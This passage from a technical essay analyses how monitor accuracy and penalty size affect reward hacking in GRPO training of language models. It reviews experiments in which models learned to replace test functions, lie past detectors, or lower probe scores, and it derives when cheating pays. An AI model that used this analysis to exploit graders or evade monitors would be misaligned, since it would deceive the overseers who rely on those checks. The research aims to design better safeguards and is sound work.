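If 4 of 16 attempts pass, each pass gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, whether a failure scores 0 or −100. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on AI systems that examine very detailed images, states the general rule that multiplying all of a group's rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to them, leaves the advantages unchanged. Any change to a two-level reward can be made with these two operations, as long as a pass still scores higher than a failure.

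One way to avoid the cancellation is to apply a multiplier after the normalisation, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) does with one that varies by prompt. Dropping the division by the standard deviation would also preserve the size of the −100, but it would only make every update from the group larger, much like a higher learning rate.

Discouraging cheating in particular requires three reward levels, one each for success, honest failure and caught cheating. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) notes that the cancellation can fail when another part of the reward, such as a bonus for correct formatting, varies within a group.

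Even with three levels, the size of the penalty has odd effects. The table shows the advantages for 16 attempts at one problem. Two are successes that score 3.5, twelve are honest failures that score 0.5, and two are cheats that would have scored 3.5 if the monitor had missed them.

| Points taken off a caught cheat | Success | Honest failure | Caught cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
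| 4 | 2.52 | −0.23 | −1.15 |
| 10 | 1.32 | 0.19 | −2.46 |
| 40 | 0.58 | 0.34 | −2.64 |

With a penalty of 3, a caught cheat gets the same reward as an honest failure, so the reward has only two levels again and does not favor failing honestly. With a penalty of 10, honest failures have a positive advantage, and the update makes wrong answers more likely. With a penalty of 40, the gap between success and honest failure has shrunk from 3.02 to 0.24, which leaves little incentive to solve the problem. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) derives the limit for groups in which every attempt fails. Once the penalty varies much more within the group than the rest of the reward does, the advantage depends on the penalty alone.

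If the monitor catches one cheat and the other 15 attempts all get the same higher reward, the cheat's advantage is −3.87, no matter how much lower its reward is.

### The break-even penalty

Let R be the reward for undetected cheating, which is the same as the reward for real success. Let V be the reward for honest failure and P the penalty, so that caught cheating earns R − P. If the monitor catches a share r of cheats:

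average reward for cheating = (1 − r)R + r(R − P) = R − rP

Cheating pays less than honest failure when R − rP is below V, which means:

P > (R − V)/r

R − V is what a policy gains by cheating when it would otherwise fail. The penalty must be at least 1.11 times this gain if the monitor catches 90% of cheats, 2 times if it catches 50%, and 10 times if it catches 10%.

A monitor may also flag honest failures, at a rate f, and take the same P points off them. Honest failure then earns V − fP on average, and the condition becomes:

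P > (R − V)/(r − f)

The denominator is Youden's J, with the false-alarm rate measured on honest failures. If J is zero or negative, no penalty can work, because raising P lowers the expected reward for honest failures at least as much as for cheats. A one-point rise in f increases the necessary penalty exactly as much as a one-point fall in r does. Similarly, according to Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), the standard economic theory of law enforcement holds that convicting an innocent person harms deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one.

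The alternative to cheating is usually an honest attempt that might succeed. If it succeeds with probability s, it earns more on average than certain failure, and the necessary penalty is smaller:

P > (1 − s)(R − V)/(r − f)

A penalty can therefore be large enough on problems that the model often solves and too small on problems that it never solves.

### Can a large fine make up for rare detection?

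Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, made a similar calculation for human offenders. In this model, a person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility than other uses of their time. Someone indifferent to risk responds only to the probability of conviction multiplied by the punishment. Halving the probability and doubling the punishment would then leave the number of offences unchanged and save money on police and courts. For such offenders, Becker concludes, the cheapest policy is to lower the probability of conviction almost to zero and raise the punishment to match.

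Becker did not think this described real offenders. Early studies of seven serious crimes in the United States found that the probability of conviction usually deterred people more than the severity of punishment. In the model, that pattern implies offenders like risk.

The equivalent policy in training would be a monitor that takes little compute and catches 1% of cheats, combined with a penalty more than 100 times the gain from cheating. GRPO's normalisation can make this policy fail. Suppose one of 16 attempts cheats, the other 15 fail honestly, and the monitor flags none of the honest failures. The cheat's advantage is 3.87 if the monitor misses it and −3.87 if the monitor catches it, for any penalty above R − V. However large the penalty, the average advantage is negative only if the monitor catches more than half of such cheats. With 1% recall, nearly every such cheat would get the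 largest possible boost.

The same effect can also help a developer. If the monitor catches 90% of cheats, a penalty slightly above R − V is enough to suppress a lone cheat. The formula (R − V)/r applies best when cheats are common and groups are large, because each group then contains missed and caught cheats in roughly their true proportions.

### Why the penalty also has an upper limit

False alarms limit the penalty from above as well. If the monitor flags sound work at a rate f, success earns R − fP on average. Suppose the model can also decline the task, earn V and never be flagged. A model that is sure of succeeding should still attempt the task only if:

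P < (R − V)/f

If r is 0.9 and f is 0.1, the penalty must be between 1.11 and 10 times the gain from cheating. But an attempt that succeeds with probability s adds only s(R − V) to the reward for declining, so the upper limit falls to s(R − V)/f. On a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, this limit equals the gain from cheating, which is below the minimum penalty of 1.11 times the gain. No penalty then meets both conditions, and the model does best by cheating if the penalty is too low or by declining if it is too high. A workable penalty exists only where s is greater than f/r, so a false-alarm rate that is harmless on easy problems can rule out every penalty on hard ones.

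### A penalty that was slightly too small

*Steering RL Training* (2025), a post on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, tested penalties on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The researchers trained it with GRPO for 200 steps on 992 medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for using the right format. The environment had a loophole that let a program replace the function that ran the tests.

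Before training, the model tried to use this loophole in 0.09% of its answers. Every unmonitored run learned to use it within about 80 to 100 steps. After training, the model cheated on the test problems 79% of the time.

The researchers then took 3 points off every output that a monitor flagged. One monitor was simulated by taking the correct verdicts and flipping 10% of them at random. In one of the three runs with this monitor, cheating still spread, reaching a fifth of outputs by about step 100. The monitor was catching about 90% of the cheats. A caught cheat kept the 0.5 points for its format, while a missed one earned the full 3.5. Cheats earned an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points, more than the 0.5 for an ordinary failure, so training reinforced cheating.

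With R = 3.5, V = 0.5 and r = 0.9, the penalty should have been above 3/0.9, or 3.33. Allowing for false alarms on 10% of honest failures raises the minimum to 3/0.8, or 3.75. The researchers suggest a penalty of 4, which would have lowered the average reward for cheating to −0.1. They add that a larger penalty would probably hurt the model's coding, because it would apply to honest programs the monitor flagged by mistake.

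The arithmetic may also explain why the outcome varied between runs. At the start, the model solved about 20% of the training problems. At that rate, an honest attempt earns 1.1 points on average, which false alarms reduce to 0.8, exactly what cheating earned with the penalty of 3. Neither strategy had an advantage on the average problem, so small chance differences could decide the outcome.

In a larger follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) made the same comparison for a later point in training. By the time cheating broke out, the model solved about 35% of the problems, and an honest attempt earned about 1.25. They also found that adding easier problems to the training set reduced cheating, as the formula with s predicts. The average solve rate can mislead, because GRPO compares attempts at the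 same problem. On problems the model never solved, cheating earned more than an honest attempt at any penalty below 3.75.

### Penalising or discarding flagged outputs

*Steering RL Training* compared the penalty with a gentler method, which discards flagged outputs so that they do not affect the update. The researchers ran each method three times with each of five monitors. These were the error-free monitor, two simulated ones with 90% and 70% accuracy, an AI judge (Claude Haiku 4.5), and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations.

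| Monitor | With the penalty | With discarding |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free | About 0% cheating | 0.9% cheating |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | Cheating spread in one of three runs | More cheating than with the penalty |
| Probe | No cheating | Cheating spread in one of three runs |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cheating did not spread | Cheating spread in two of three runs |

Across all five monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four of the runs with discarding and one of the runs with the penalty. Much of the difference arises because a discarded cheat brings neither reward nor penalty, while a cheat the monitor misses earns the full reward. Discarding makes rewarded cheats rarer, but it doesn't make cheating a losing strategy unless the monitor catches every case.

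Discarding outputs can also shrink the batch. In one failed run, the monitor discarded more than half the outputs, so the few cheats it missed had a large influence on each update. Cheating rose slightly even with the error-free monitor. That monitor flagged only programs that failed the real tests, so correct programs that also replaced the test function stayed in training and became more common.

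Penalising flagged programs harmed coding skill more than discarding them did. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with discarding solved 2.3 percentage points more of the test problems (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). When the monitor wrongly flags an honest program, a penalty pushes the model away from whatever that program did, while discarding only loses the example. With either method, less accurate monitors left the model worse at coding. With the error-free monitor, both methods produced models that coded better than those trained in an environment without the loophole. This surprised the researchers, who did not establish the cause.

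Penalties based on the AI judge worked better than the break-even formula predicts. The judge caught about 85% to 95% of cheats, but its accuracy during training was only about 50%. In runs with little cheating, accuracy is close to 1 − f, so the judge must have flagged around half of the honest outputs. J was therefore about 0.4, which gives a break-even penalty of about 7.5 on problems the model cannot solve. Yet a penalty of 3 was enough in all three runs. One possible reason is that the judge also recognised correct programs that replaced the test function. Penalising those would have suppressed the habit before the model could use it to cheat. Three runs are too few to test this. Both methods badly hurt the model's coding when they relied on the judge.

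### When detection falls during training

The break-even formulas treat r as fixed, but a monitor's accuracy can change during training. In the runs of *Steering RL Training* where cheating spread, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points between the first ten steps and the last ten. In the other runs, it fell slightly or rose. The researchers saw some signs that the model was learning to escape detection, but they had too few failed runs to be sure.

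Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a model has learned to evade a monitor, because it changes with the share of flawed outputs. A monitor that catches 70% of cheats and flags 10% of honest outputs would be 90% accurate if no outputs were cheats and 70% accurate if all of them were, even if the model never learned to evade it. A fall in recall, the share of cheats the monitor catches, would be better evidence of evasion.

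The follow-up by Wong and colleagues is stronger evidence because it used ten runs per setting and compared realistic monitors with simulated ones that made purely random errors. The realistic monitors were a large AI judge, Qwen3 235B, and a probe trained on data from other tasks. Most runs penalised by a realistic monitor ended in cheating. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as realistic monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. Patterned errors therefore did more damage than expected from their rate, as the planted errors did in answer checkers.

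Wong and colleagues also measured how much training changed the probe's scores. They scored each output twice with the probe, using the trained model's activations and then the original model's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores were 0.24 lower on average with the trained model's activations. Calculating the penalty from the probe's recall before training would not have accounted for this drop.

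The probe in the earlier experiment had done much better, stopping cheating in all three runs with a penalty. The researchers had trained it on examples of cheating from the same environment. When Wong and colleagues did the same, using cheats from three unmonitored runs, their probe also suppressed cheating. It worked best when they repeated those three runs with the same random seeds, and its scores did not drift. With seven new seeds, the scores fell by 0.32, so these models had learned to lower them even though they were not cheating much.

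Wong and colleagues conclude that frequent or heavy penalties suppress cheating better but are more likely to teach the model to evade detection, because the monitor comes to dominate the reward. For example, in the table of advantages, avoiding a flag is worth more than solving the problem when the penalty is 10.

### Lie detectors that should have been good enough

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested a case where the break-even recall is easy to calculate. They built a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with one truthful answer and one deceptive answer that contradicted information in the prompt. In their scenario, cheap reviewers prefer a lie they don't notice. A lie detector reads the original model's activations and decides which answers go to a careful reviewer.

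An undetected lie scores 2 points, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1. A false alarm doesn't lower a truthful answer's score, because the careful reviewer clears the answer. If r is the fraction of lies detected, a lie scores 2 − 3r on average, so a truthful answer scores higher whenever r is above one third.

Cundy and Gleave used these values to simulate the reviewers' choices between pairs of answers. They trained a reward model on those choices, then used it to train a policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The policies trained with GRPO became honest only when the detector caught far more than a third of the lies. The paper's main text gives the threshold as a recall of about 70% to 75%, while an appendix gives about 60% with the standard reward model and about 75% with a more powerful one. Below the threshold, more than 85% of answers were lies.

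Three of the trained policies show how misleading the average reward can be:

| Training method | Detector's recall on the dataset | Average reward for a lie at that recall | Share of the policy's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| DPO, which uses fixed pairs of answers | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

A truthful answer earned 1 in every case, so all three policies should have been honest. But the detector's recall on the dataset did not carry over to the policy's own answers. The detector in the first row caught 57% of the lies in the dataset but almost none of the trained policy's lies, so lying earned that policy close to 2 points.

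Average recall doesn't show how recall differs between kinds of lies. Suppose a detector with 70% recall catches every lie of most kinds and misses every lie of the other kinds. The average lie in the dataset earns −0.1, but a lie that the detector misses earns 2. A policy that learns to tell only the kinds of lies that are missed has no reason to be honest, and a larger penalty for detected lies would not change that. Recall on the least detectable lies that the policy can learn to tell therefore matters more than average recall.

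GRPO's normalisation may explain part of the gap. When a group contains a single lie among truthful answers, the lie is reinforced on average unless the detector catches more than half of such lies, which raises the break-even recall from one third to one half. This is only approximate, because the reward model gave continuous scores rather than exactly three levels.

Every imperfect detector leaves some lies unpunished, so it is not obvious why high recall worked. One reason is that the reward model has to learn which lies escape detection, and it sees fewer examples of them as recall rises. When the detector caught 70% of lies, the more powerful reward model recognised about 55% of the undetected ones. When the detector caught 88%, the reward model recognised about 35%. As recall rose over this range, the share of the policy's answers that were lies fell from about 90% to about 25%. Cundy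 and Gleave doubt that such a modest change in the reward model could explain such a large change in the policy.

The more powerful reward model also needed a more accurate detector to produce an honest policy. This reward model was better at reproducing the detector's mistakes, so the policy could learn more from them. A developer who improved the reward model without improving the detector could make the policy less honest.

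### Keeping the policy close to an honest model

A KL penalty can keep recall from falling by limiting how far the policy moves from the answers on which the developer measured the detector. Cundy and Gleave started with a model that rarely lied. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong KL penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. With a detector that caught about 90%, the strength of the KL penalty mattered much less.

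This protection depends on an honest starting model and limits what the policy can learn. The dataset did not measure how useful answers were, so the experiment could not detect any loss of usefulness from the stronger KL penalty. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the largest models would accept a stronger penalty, since training for reasoning models uses increasingly weak ones.

Training on answers that the policy did not write itself gave more consistent protection. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so the policy cannot learn by trial and error which new lies earn a reward. At realistic levels of recall, fewer than 25% of answers from DPO policies were lies, and changing the KL penalty made little difference. Lying increased gradually as recall fell, without the sudden jump that occurred under GRPO. However, DPO usually produces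 less capable models.

DPO did not always produce the more honest policy, however. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, the GRPO policy in the table lied in 8% of its answers. GPT-4o judged which answers were lies and agreed with people 91% of the time, so small differences at this level mean little.

In a preliminary experiment, Cundy and Gleave removed the careful reviewer and gave every flagged answer a reward of −1, even if it was truthful. Policies were mostly honest when recall was between 80% and 90%. Above 90%, where false alarms became substantial, lying increased again, and one policy trained at 95% recall lied much more than the others. Average rewards do not explain the increase, because even with 99.8% recall and a 25% false-alarm rate, a truthful answer would average a reward of 0.5 and a lie about −1. Cundy and Gleave suggest that penalising truthful answers gave the reward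 model extra information about what the detector flags, which the policy could exploit. If so, choosing a threshold that raises recall but causes more false alarms could help a policy evade the detector.

### Scoring wrong answers below "I don't know"

The same arithmetic applies when the flaw is a wrong answer and the honest alternative is to admit not knowing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that most benchmarks encourage guessing because they give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" can never score better than a guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined used this right-or-wrong scoring.

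The paper proposes taking off points for wrong answers and stating the rule in the instructions, as some school and university entrance exams have done. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence threshold above which the model should answer. If a model is right with probability c, its expected score for answering is c − (1 − c)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for a threshold of 90%. For 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.

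These thresholds assume an error-free grader. The paper notes that many benchmarks use language models to compare answers, and that these sometimes pass a wrong one. A model that maximises its score should answer when its chance of passing is above t. That chance is c(1 − f) + (1 − c)m, so the model should answer when:

c > (t − m)/J

With a penalty of 9, t is 0.9, so if the grader makes no errors, the model should answer when it is more than 90% confident. If the grader passes half of all wrong answers, the threshold drops to 80%, because a wrong answer now loses 4 points on average instead of 9. If it passes 90% of them, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess.

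| Wrong answers passed | Correct answers rejected | Confidence needed when the penalty is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 90% |
| 20% | 0% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 5% | 94.7% |
| 0% | 10% | 100% |

A developer who knew that the grader passed half of all wrong answers could restore the 90% threshold by raising the penalty to 19. This correction works only if the misses are random and the model cannot exploit them.

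False alarms have the opposite effect and need to be much rarer. When the grader rejects 10% of correct answers, an answer that is certainly right earns an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as "I don't know". The penalty is then at its upper limit, (R − V)/f = 10, because a rejected answer scores 10 points less than an accepted one. A high penalty that works with a careful grader could therefore teach a model to stop answering if the grader is an exact-match checker that often rejects correct answers.

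When used as a reward in GRPO, this scoring rule depends on the model sometimes saying "I don't know". Suppose 8 of 16 attempts at a question are correct, 7 are wrong and 1 abstains. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the abstention has the same advantage as a wrong answer, −1. With a penalty of 9 for wrong answers, its advantage is 0.70, so the update makes abstaining more likely. But if all 16 attempts give an answer, there are only two reward levels, and the advantages are the same with or without the penalty. A developer would first have to get the model to abstain sometimes, for example by stating the penalty in the prompt.

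## Setting thresholds, combining judges and correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows roughly how often a grader errs can adjust for those errors without building a better grader. Raising the pass mark reduces missed flaws but increases false alarms, and lowering it does the reverse. Combining several judges can sometimes reduce both. If the developer knows both error rates, simple arithmetic can remove their average effect from a benchmark score or a training reward. These methods rely on independence assumptions that real graders often violate.

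### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose a grader gives each output a probability p of being flawed. Let c_m be the cost of a miss and c_f the cost of a false alarm. Passing the output costs p × c_m on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × c_f. Flagging is cheaper when:

p > c_f / (c_f + c_m)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should flag every output with more than a 10% chance of being flawed (Elkan, 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*). About nine in ten of the outputs just above that threshold will be sound.

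The rule works only if the judge's probabilities are accurate, and the correct probability for the same evidence changes with the share of flawed outputs. Suppose a developer calibrates a judge on a task where 8% of outputs are flawed, and the judge gives one output a 10% chance of being flawed. On a harder task where half the outputs are flawed, the same evidence implies a chance of about 56%. A developer who kept the old probabilities would pass many outputs that the rule would flag if the probabilities were correct.

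Choosing the threshold with the highest J also assumes a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm. J weights the miss rate and the false-alarm rate equally, although the first is a fraction of the flawed outputs and the second is a fraction of the sound ones. If 8% of outputs are flawed, maximising J minimises the total harm from errors only when a miss is 11.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. If 98% are flawed, it does so only when a false alarm is 49 times as harmful as a miss.

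The lenient and harsh graders from the first section both had a J of 0.25. If a miss is weighted nine times as heavily as a false alarm, the lenient grader has the lower weighted error total on the batch with 80 flawed outputs in 1,000 (550 against 680). The harsh grader's total is far lower on the batch where half the outputs are flawed (575 against 3,175).

### Capping the miss rate

When nobody can estimate how much harm a miss does, a developer can set a maximum miss rate and then choose the threshold that produces the fewest false alarms without exceeding that limit. This is the Neyman-Pearson approach, developed for hypothesis tests in the 1930s. The limit does not depend on how common flaws are.

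A developer needs many labelled flawed outputs to show that a grader's miss rate is below a strict cap. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the grader must catch every flaw in a random sample of 299 flawed outputs. If 8% of outputs are flawed, finding that many means labelling about 3,700 outputs.

The cap also doesn't limit false alarms. If a judge rates an answer consisting only of "Solution" as correct with high confidence, that answer will pass at almost any threshold. A threshold strict enough to reject it would also reject nearly every other answer.

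### Misses that multiply during training

If the relative weight of misses and false alarms is set before training, each miss counts as one bad output, but a miss that the model can exploit leads to more misses. The grader described earlier is perfect except that it passes every answer containing "certainly". In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 200 of which are sound, the word appears in 40 flawed answers and 10 sound ones. The grader therefore passes 40 flawed answers. If the developer made it reject every answer containing the word, it would catch those 40 but wrongly reject the 10 sound ones.

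If a false alarm is counted as five times as bad as a miss, closing the loophole looks slightly worse before training than leaving it open, at 50 units of harm against 40. But after the four rounds of training described earlier, the open loophole would pass about 776 flawed answers in every 1,000, about 19 times the estimate made before training. The strict rule would by then raise no false alarms, because the policy would have stopped using the word.

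This matters only for misses that the policy can make more common. In Zhang's experiment with leaky code tests, misses did not become noticeably more common, so a ratio set in advance would have been roughly right.

### Voting and vetoes

Suppose four judges each miss 50% of flaws and reject 5% of sound outputs, and their errors are independent. The number of judges who must object before an output fails then sets the trade-off:

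| Objections needed, out of four judges | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any judge can veto) | 6% | 19% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 31% | 1.4% | 0.67 |
| 3 (a majority) | 69% | 0.05% | 0.31 |
| 4 | 94% | under 0.001% | 0.06 |

When judges usually overlook a flaw, a majority vote misses it more often than a single judge does, because most of the judges will rarely flag it together. A panel of lenient judges therefore needs to reject on fewer votes than a majority.

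Jain and colleagues applied this idea to their fourteen judges of programming feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback, while the rule described earlier, which lets any four judges veto an item, caught 30.9%.

The judges' errors were far from independent. All fourteen judges missed the same invalid item about 26% of the time, and all fourteen caught it 2% of the time. If each judge had caught a quarter of the invalid items independently, all fourteen would have missed the same item only about 2% of the time and would almost never have all caught it.

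No voting rule can catch a flaw that every judge misses, so even letting any one of the fourteen judges veto an item could have caught at most 74% of the invalid feedback. Such a veto could also have rejected up to 42% of the valid items, because the judges unanimously accepted only about 58% of them.

The four-vote veto was better at scoring models than at filtering their feedback. Its estimate of how much of a model's feedback was valid was off by at most 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for a majority vote and 17.6 for the worst single judge. Much of this accuracy came from its errors cancelling out. With 7.5% of the feedback invalid, the veto wrongly passed about 5% of all items and wrongly rejected about 4%. If half the feedback had been invalid, a veto with the same error rates would have estimated the valid share at 82%.

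Missing verdicts also affected the majority vote. Judges failed to return a usable label for 9.7% of items, and the vote's largest error was 14.8 points before the researchers repaired some of these gaps. The veto was hardly affected because it counts only actual objections, but choosing four as its threshold still required human labels.

Other evidence points to shared errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which nine leading judges carried only about as much information as two independent votes. Methods that allow for correlated errors closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting there. In another study, such a method beat majority voting on most benchmarks and kept two of the empty phrases that fool judges from working. Neither group tested its method in training. Because judges share errors, one that sees different evidence, such as the result of running the code, may add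 more than another model reading the same text.

### Correcting a measured score

With known error rates, a developer can estimate how many outputs are sound without knowing which ones. If a is the share of sound outputs, the observed pass rate is a(1 − f) + (1 − a)m. Solving for a gives:

sound share = (observed pass rate − m) / (1 − f − m)

The denominator is J. The lenient grader, with m = 0.70 and f = 0.05, passed 82.5% of the harder batch. The formula gives (0.825 − 0.70)/0.25 = 0.50, which is the true share.

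Dividing by J also magnifies every error in the inputs. The table shows what happens with 1,000 outputs, half of them sound, when f is 5%:

| True miss rate | J | Pass rate | 95% margin on the corrected share | Estimate if the developer sets m 2 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 50% | ±3 points | 49% |
| 70% | 0.25 | 82.5% | ±9 points | 46% |
| 85% | 0.10 | 90% | ±19 points | 38% |
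| 90% | 0.05 | 92.5% | ±33 points | 17% |

The margins cover only chance variation in the pass rate. When J = 0, the pass rate does not depend on quality, so the formula divides by zero.

The formula also requires m and f to be the same for the new model as for the outputs used to measure them. One judge mentioned earlier caught 68% of a weak model's flaws but only 17% of a strong model's. Suppose that judge has a false-alarm rate of 5% and 80% of the strong model's answers are sound. It would pass 92.6% of the strong model's answers. Correcting with the miss rate measured on the weak model would raise the estimate to 96%, further from the true 80% than the uncorrected pass rate.

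### Estimating the error rates from many judges

Jain and colleagues extended this correction to all their judges at once. Fourteen models had each judged feedback from the same fourteen models, giving 196 pass rates. Jain and colleagues used these to estimate the valid share of each model's feedback and two error rates for each judge, 42 unknowns in all. They looked for values that reproduced the pass rates and matched human labels where these existed, giving the most weight to matching each judge's flaw recall.

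The regression needed human labels because a pass rate of 95% could mean that 95% of the feedback is valid and the judge is perfect, or that 90% is valid and the judge passes half of the invalid feedback. Without labels, the regression tended to treat the judges as accurate, and its largest error averaged 15.8 points. With labels for one model's feedback, the regression matched the best veto, and with labels for five, the error fell to 1.2 points.

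Jain and colleagues describe this as a twofold improvement over the veto. That may overstate the regression's advantage, because its 1.2-point error is an average over tests that each held out one model, while the veto's 2.8 points is its largest error across six models. The regression also assumes that each judge has the same error rates for every model's feedback, which the researchers call a strong assumption. It corrects only the overall score, so it cannot identify invalid items.

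### Correcting the reward

Rad and colleagues predict that more computing power can compensate for random errors in rewards as long as J is positive. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this by training two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics with planted errors and varying the number of attempts per problem. The gap in accuracy persisted even with many more attempts. Extra attempts are not the same as extra training steps, though, so a longer run might still have closed the gap.

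The alternative is to correct the reward itself. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. Their backward correction applies the score formula to each verdict:

corrected reward = (reward − m) / (1 − f − m)

For the lenient grader with m = 0.70 and f = 0.05, the corrected reward is 1.2 for a pass and −2.8 for a rejection. A sound output then averages 0.95 × 1.2 − 0.05 × 2.8 = 1, and a flawed one averages 0.70 × 1.2 − 0.30 × 2.8 = 0. These are the rewards an error-free grader would give. Individual rewards become noisier, because the gap between a pass and a rejection grows from 1 to 1/J, or 4.

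The forward correction needs only the false-alarm rate, f. It weights the updates so that sound outputs have no effect on average and flawed ones become less likely. A pass gets a weight of f and a rejection gets −(1 − f). The average weight is then (1 − f)f − f(1 − f) = 0 for a sound output and −J for a flawed one. The miss rate changes the size of the average update but not its direction.

During training, Cai and colleagues estimate f, the share of correct answers that a rule-based checker rejects, by having a small AI judge recheck some of the rejected answers. Suppose the checker passes 600 of 1,000 answers, all of them correct, and the judge rechecks 40 of the 400 rejected answers and finds that 6 are correct. At that rate, about 60 of the 400 are correct, so f is about 60/660, or 9%.

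Gupta and Joshi report that when planted false alarms depended on answer format, a model trained with the forward correction scored 31.2, against 20.4 without correction. With real graders, the corrections raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward.

### What a correction changes under GRPO

GRPO's normalisation cancels the backward correction if a developer applies the correction first, because the corrected reward still has only two levels. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) offers two ways to avoid this. One divides by an estimate of the standard deviation the rewards would have had without errors. The other uses Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by its standard deviation.

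One experiment used Dr. GRPO to train two small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two existing reward models as graders. It held back 20% of the training problems to measure the graders' error rates.

| Grader | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Policy | Accuracy without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6% | 32.4% | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6% | 74.9% |
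| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6% | 32.4% | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 59.2% |

On a coding benchmark, with a grader that passed 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of error rates for all problems, so under Dr. GRPO the correction only multiplies every advantage by the same number, 1/J. A developer could get the same update from the uncorrected rewards by weakening the KL penalty and raising the learning rate. The scaling can still help, because errors weaken the reward relative to the penalty. It may also explain why, in a test with planted errors, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% accuracy with the correction but only 65.7% when trained on error-free rewards. A method that only restored the clean signal should not beat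 training on error-free rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation.

El Mansouri and colleagues' GRPO experiments suggest how much results vary between runs. In one version they corrected the rewards, then divided them by their standard deviation. By their analysis, this division cancels the correction, so the result should match uncorrected training. Instead, it was 3.7 points lower with one grader and 0.8 points higher with the other. The full correction gained 2.7 and 2.8 points, which are smaller changes than the 3.7-point drop. They read the drop as evidence that both parts of their method are necessary, but chance is a simpler explanation.

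Measuring the rates accurately also takes more data when J is low. The researchers derive a sample size that guarantees an accurate estimate of J and grows in proportion to 1/J². To get within 10% of the true value with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 1,400 sound and 1,400 flawed outputs when J is 0.8, and about 14,000 of each when J is 0.25. The guarantee is conservative, so smaller samples may be enough. It also applies only to the kind of flaw in the sample, and El Mansouri and colleagues made their flawed answers by changing numbers in correct ones.

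### Why the corrections fail against a loophole

Both corrections assume that every flawed output has the same chance of passing. But an answer that exploits a loophole always passes, and the backward correction gives every pass the same reward, so it cannot distinguish that answer from a correct one.

Updating the miss rate during training would make the problem worse. With the "certainly" loophole, the miss rate starts at 5%, so the corrected rewards are 1 for a pass and −0.05 for a rejection. Once the miss rate reaches 97%, a flawed answer still earns 1 if it contains "certainly" but gets about −32 if it doesn't. Under Dr. GRPO, the correction would then make the incentive to use the word about 33 times as strong as in uncorrected training.

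According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction against an exploitable miss. They cite a test on a milder violation of the assumption, in which the answer key contained the model's own wrong answers. The forward correction failed even with the true error rates. Ordinary checkers may also violate the assumption. In another study in the survey, a rule-based checker's failures tended to occur together among eight attempts at the same problem, with a correlation of 0.53, although the problem's difficulty may explain part of this.

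### Learning only from rejections

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* describes a method for developers who trust only a grader's rejections. It makes rejected outputs less likely and never directly rewards a pass, so the developer can avoid estimating the miss rate. The push against an output weakens once the policy produces it less often than the starting model did. The method also multiplies each update by the share of the group of outputs that passed, so a group with no passes has no effect.

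In the paper's measurements on the coding benchmark TACO, the public tests caught 88% of the wrong programs that Qwen3-4B wrote, yet 64.5% of the programs that passed were wrong. Passes were this unreliable because correct programs were rare, so the 12% of wrong programs that the tests missed outnumbered the correct programs that passed.

The researchers trained two models on code, logic and mathematics and measured the share of problems each solved at least once in 16 attempts. The method averaged 52.9% with Qwen3-4B and 52.1% with Qwen3-8B, about four points above GRPO with both. This measure favours varied attempts, so it doesn't show that the first attempt improved as much.

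A model still has an incentive to exploit a grader's misses even when passes earn no direct reward. When rejected outputs become less likely, the probability they lose goes to the outputs that pass, including any that use a loophole. The method should slow the spread of an exploit but cannot reverse it.

### Maximise J or avoid misses first?

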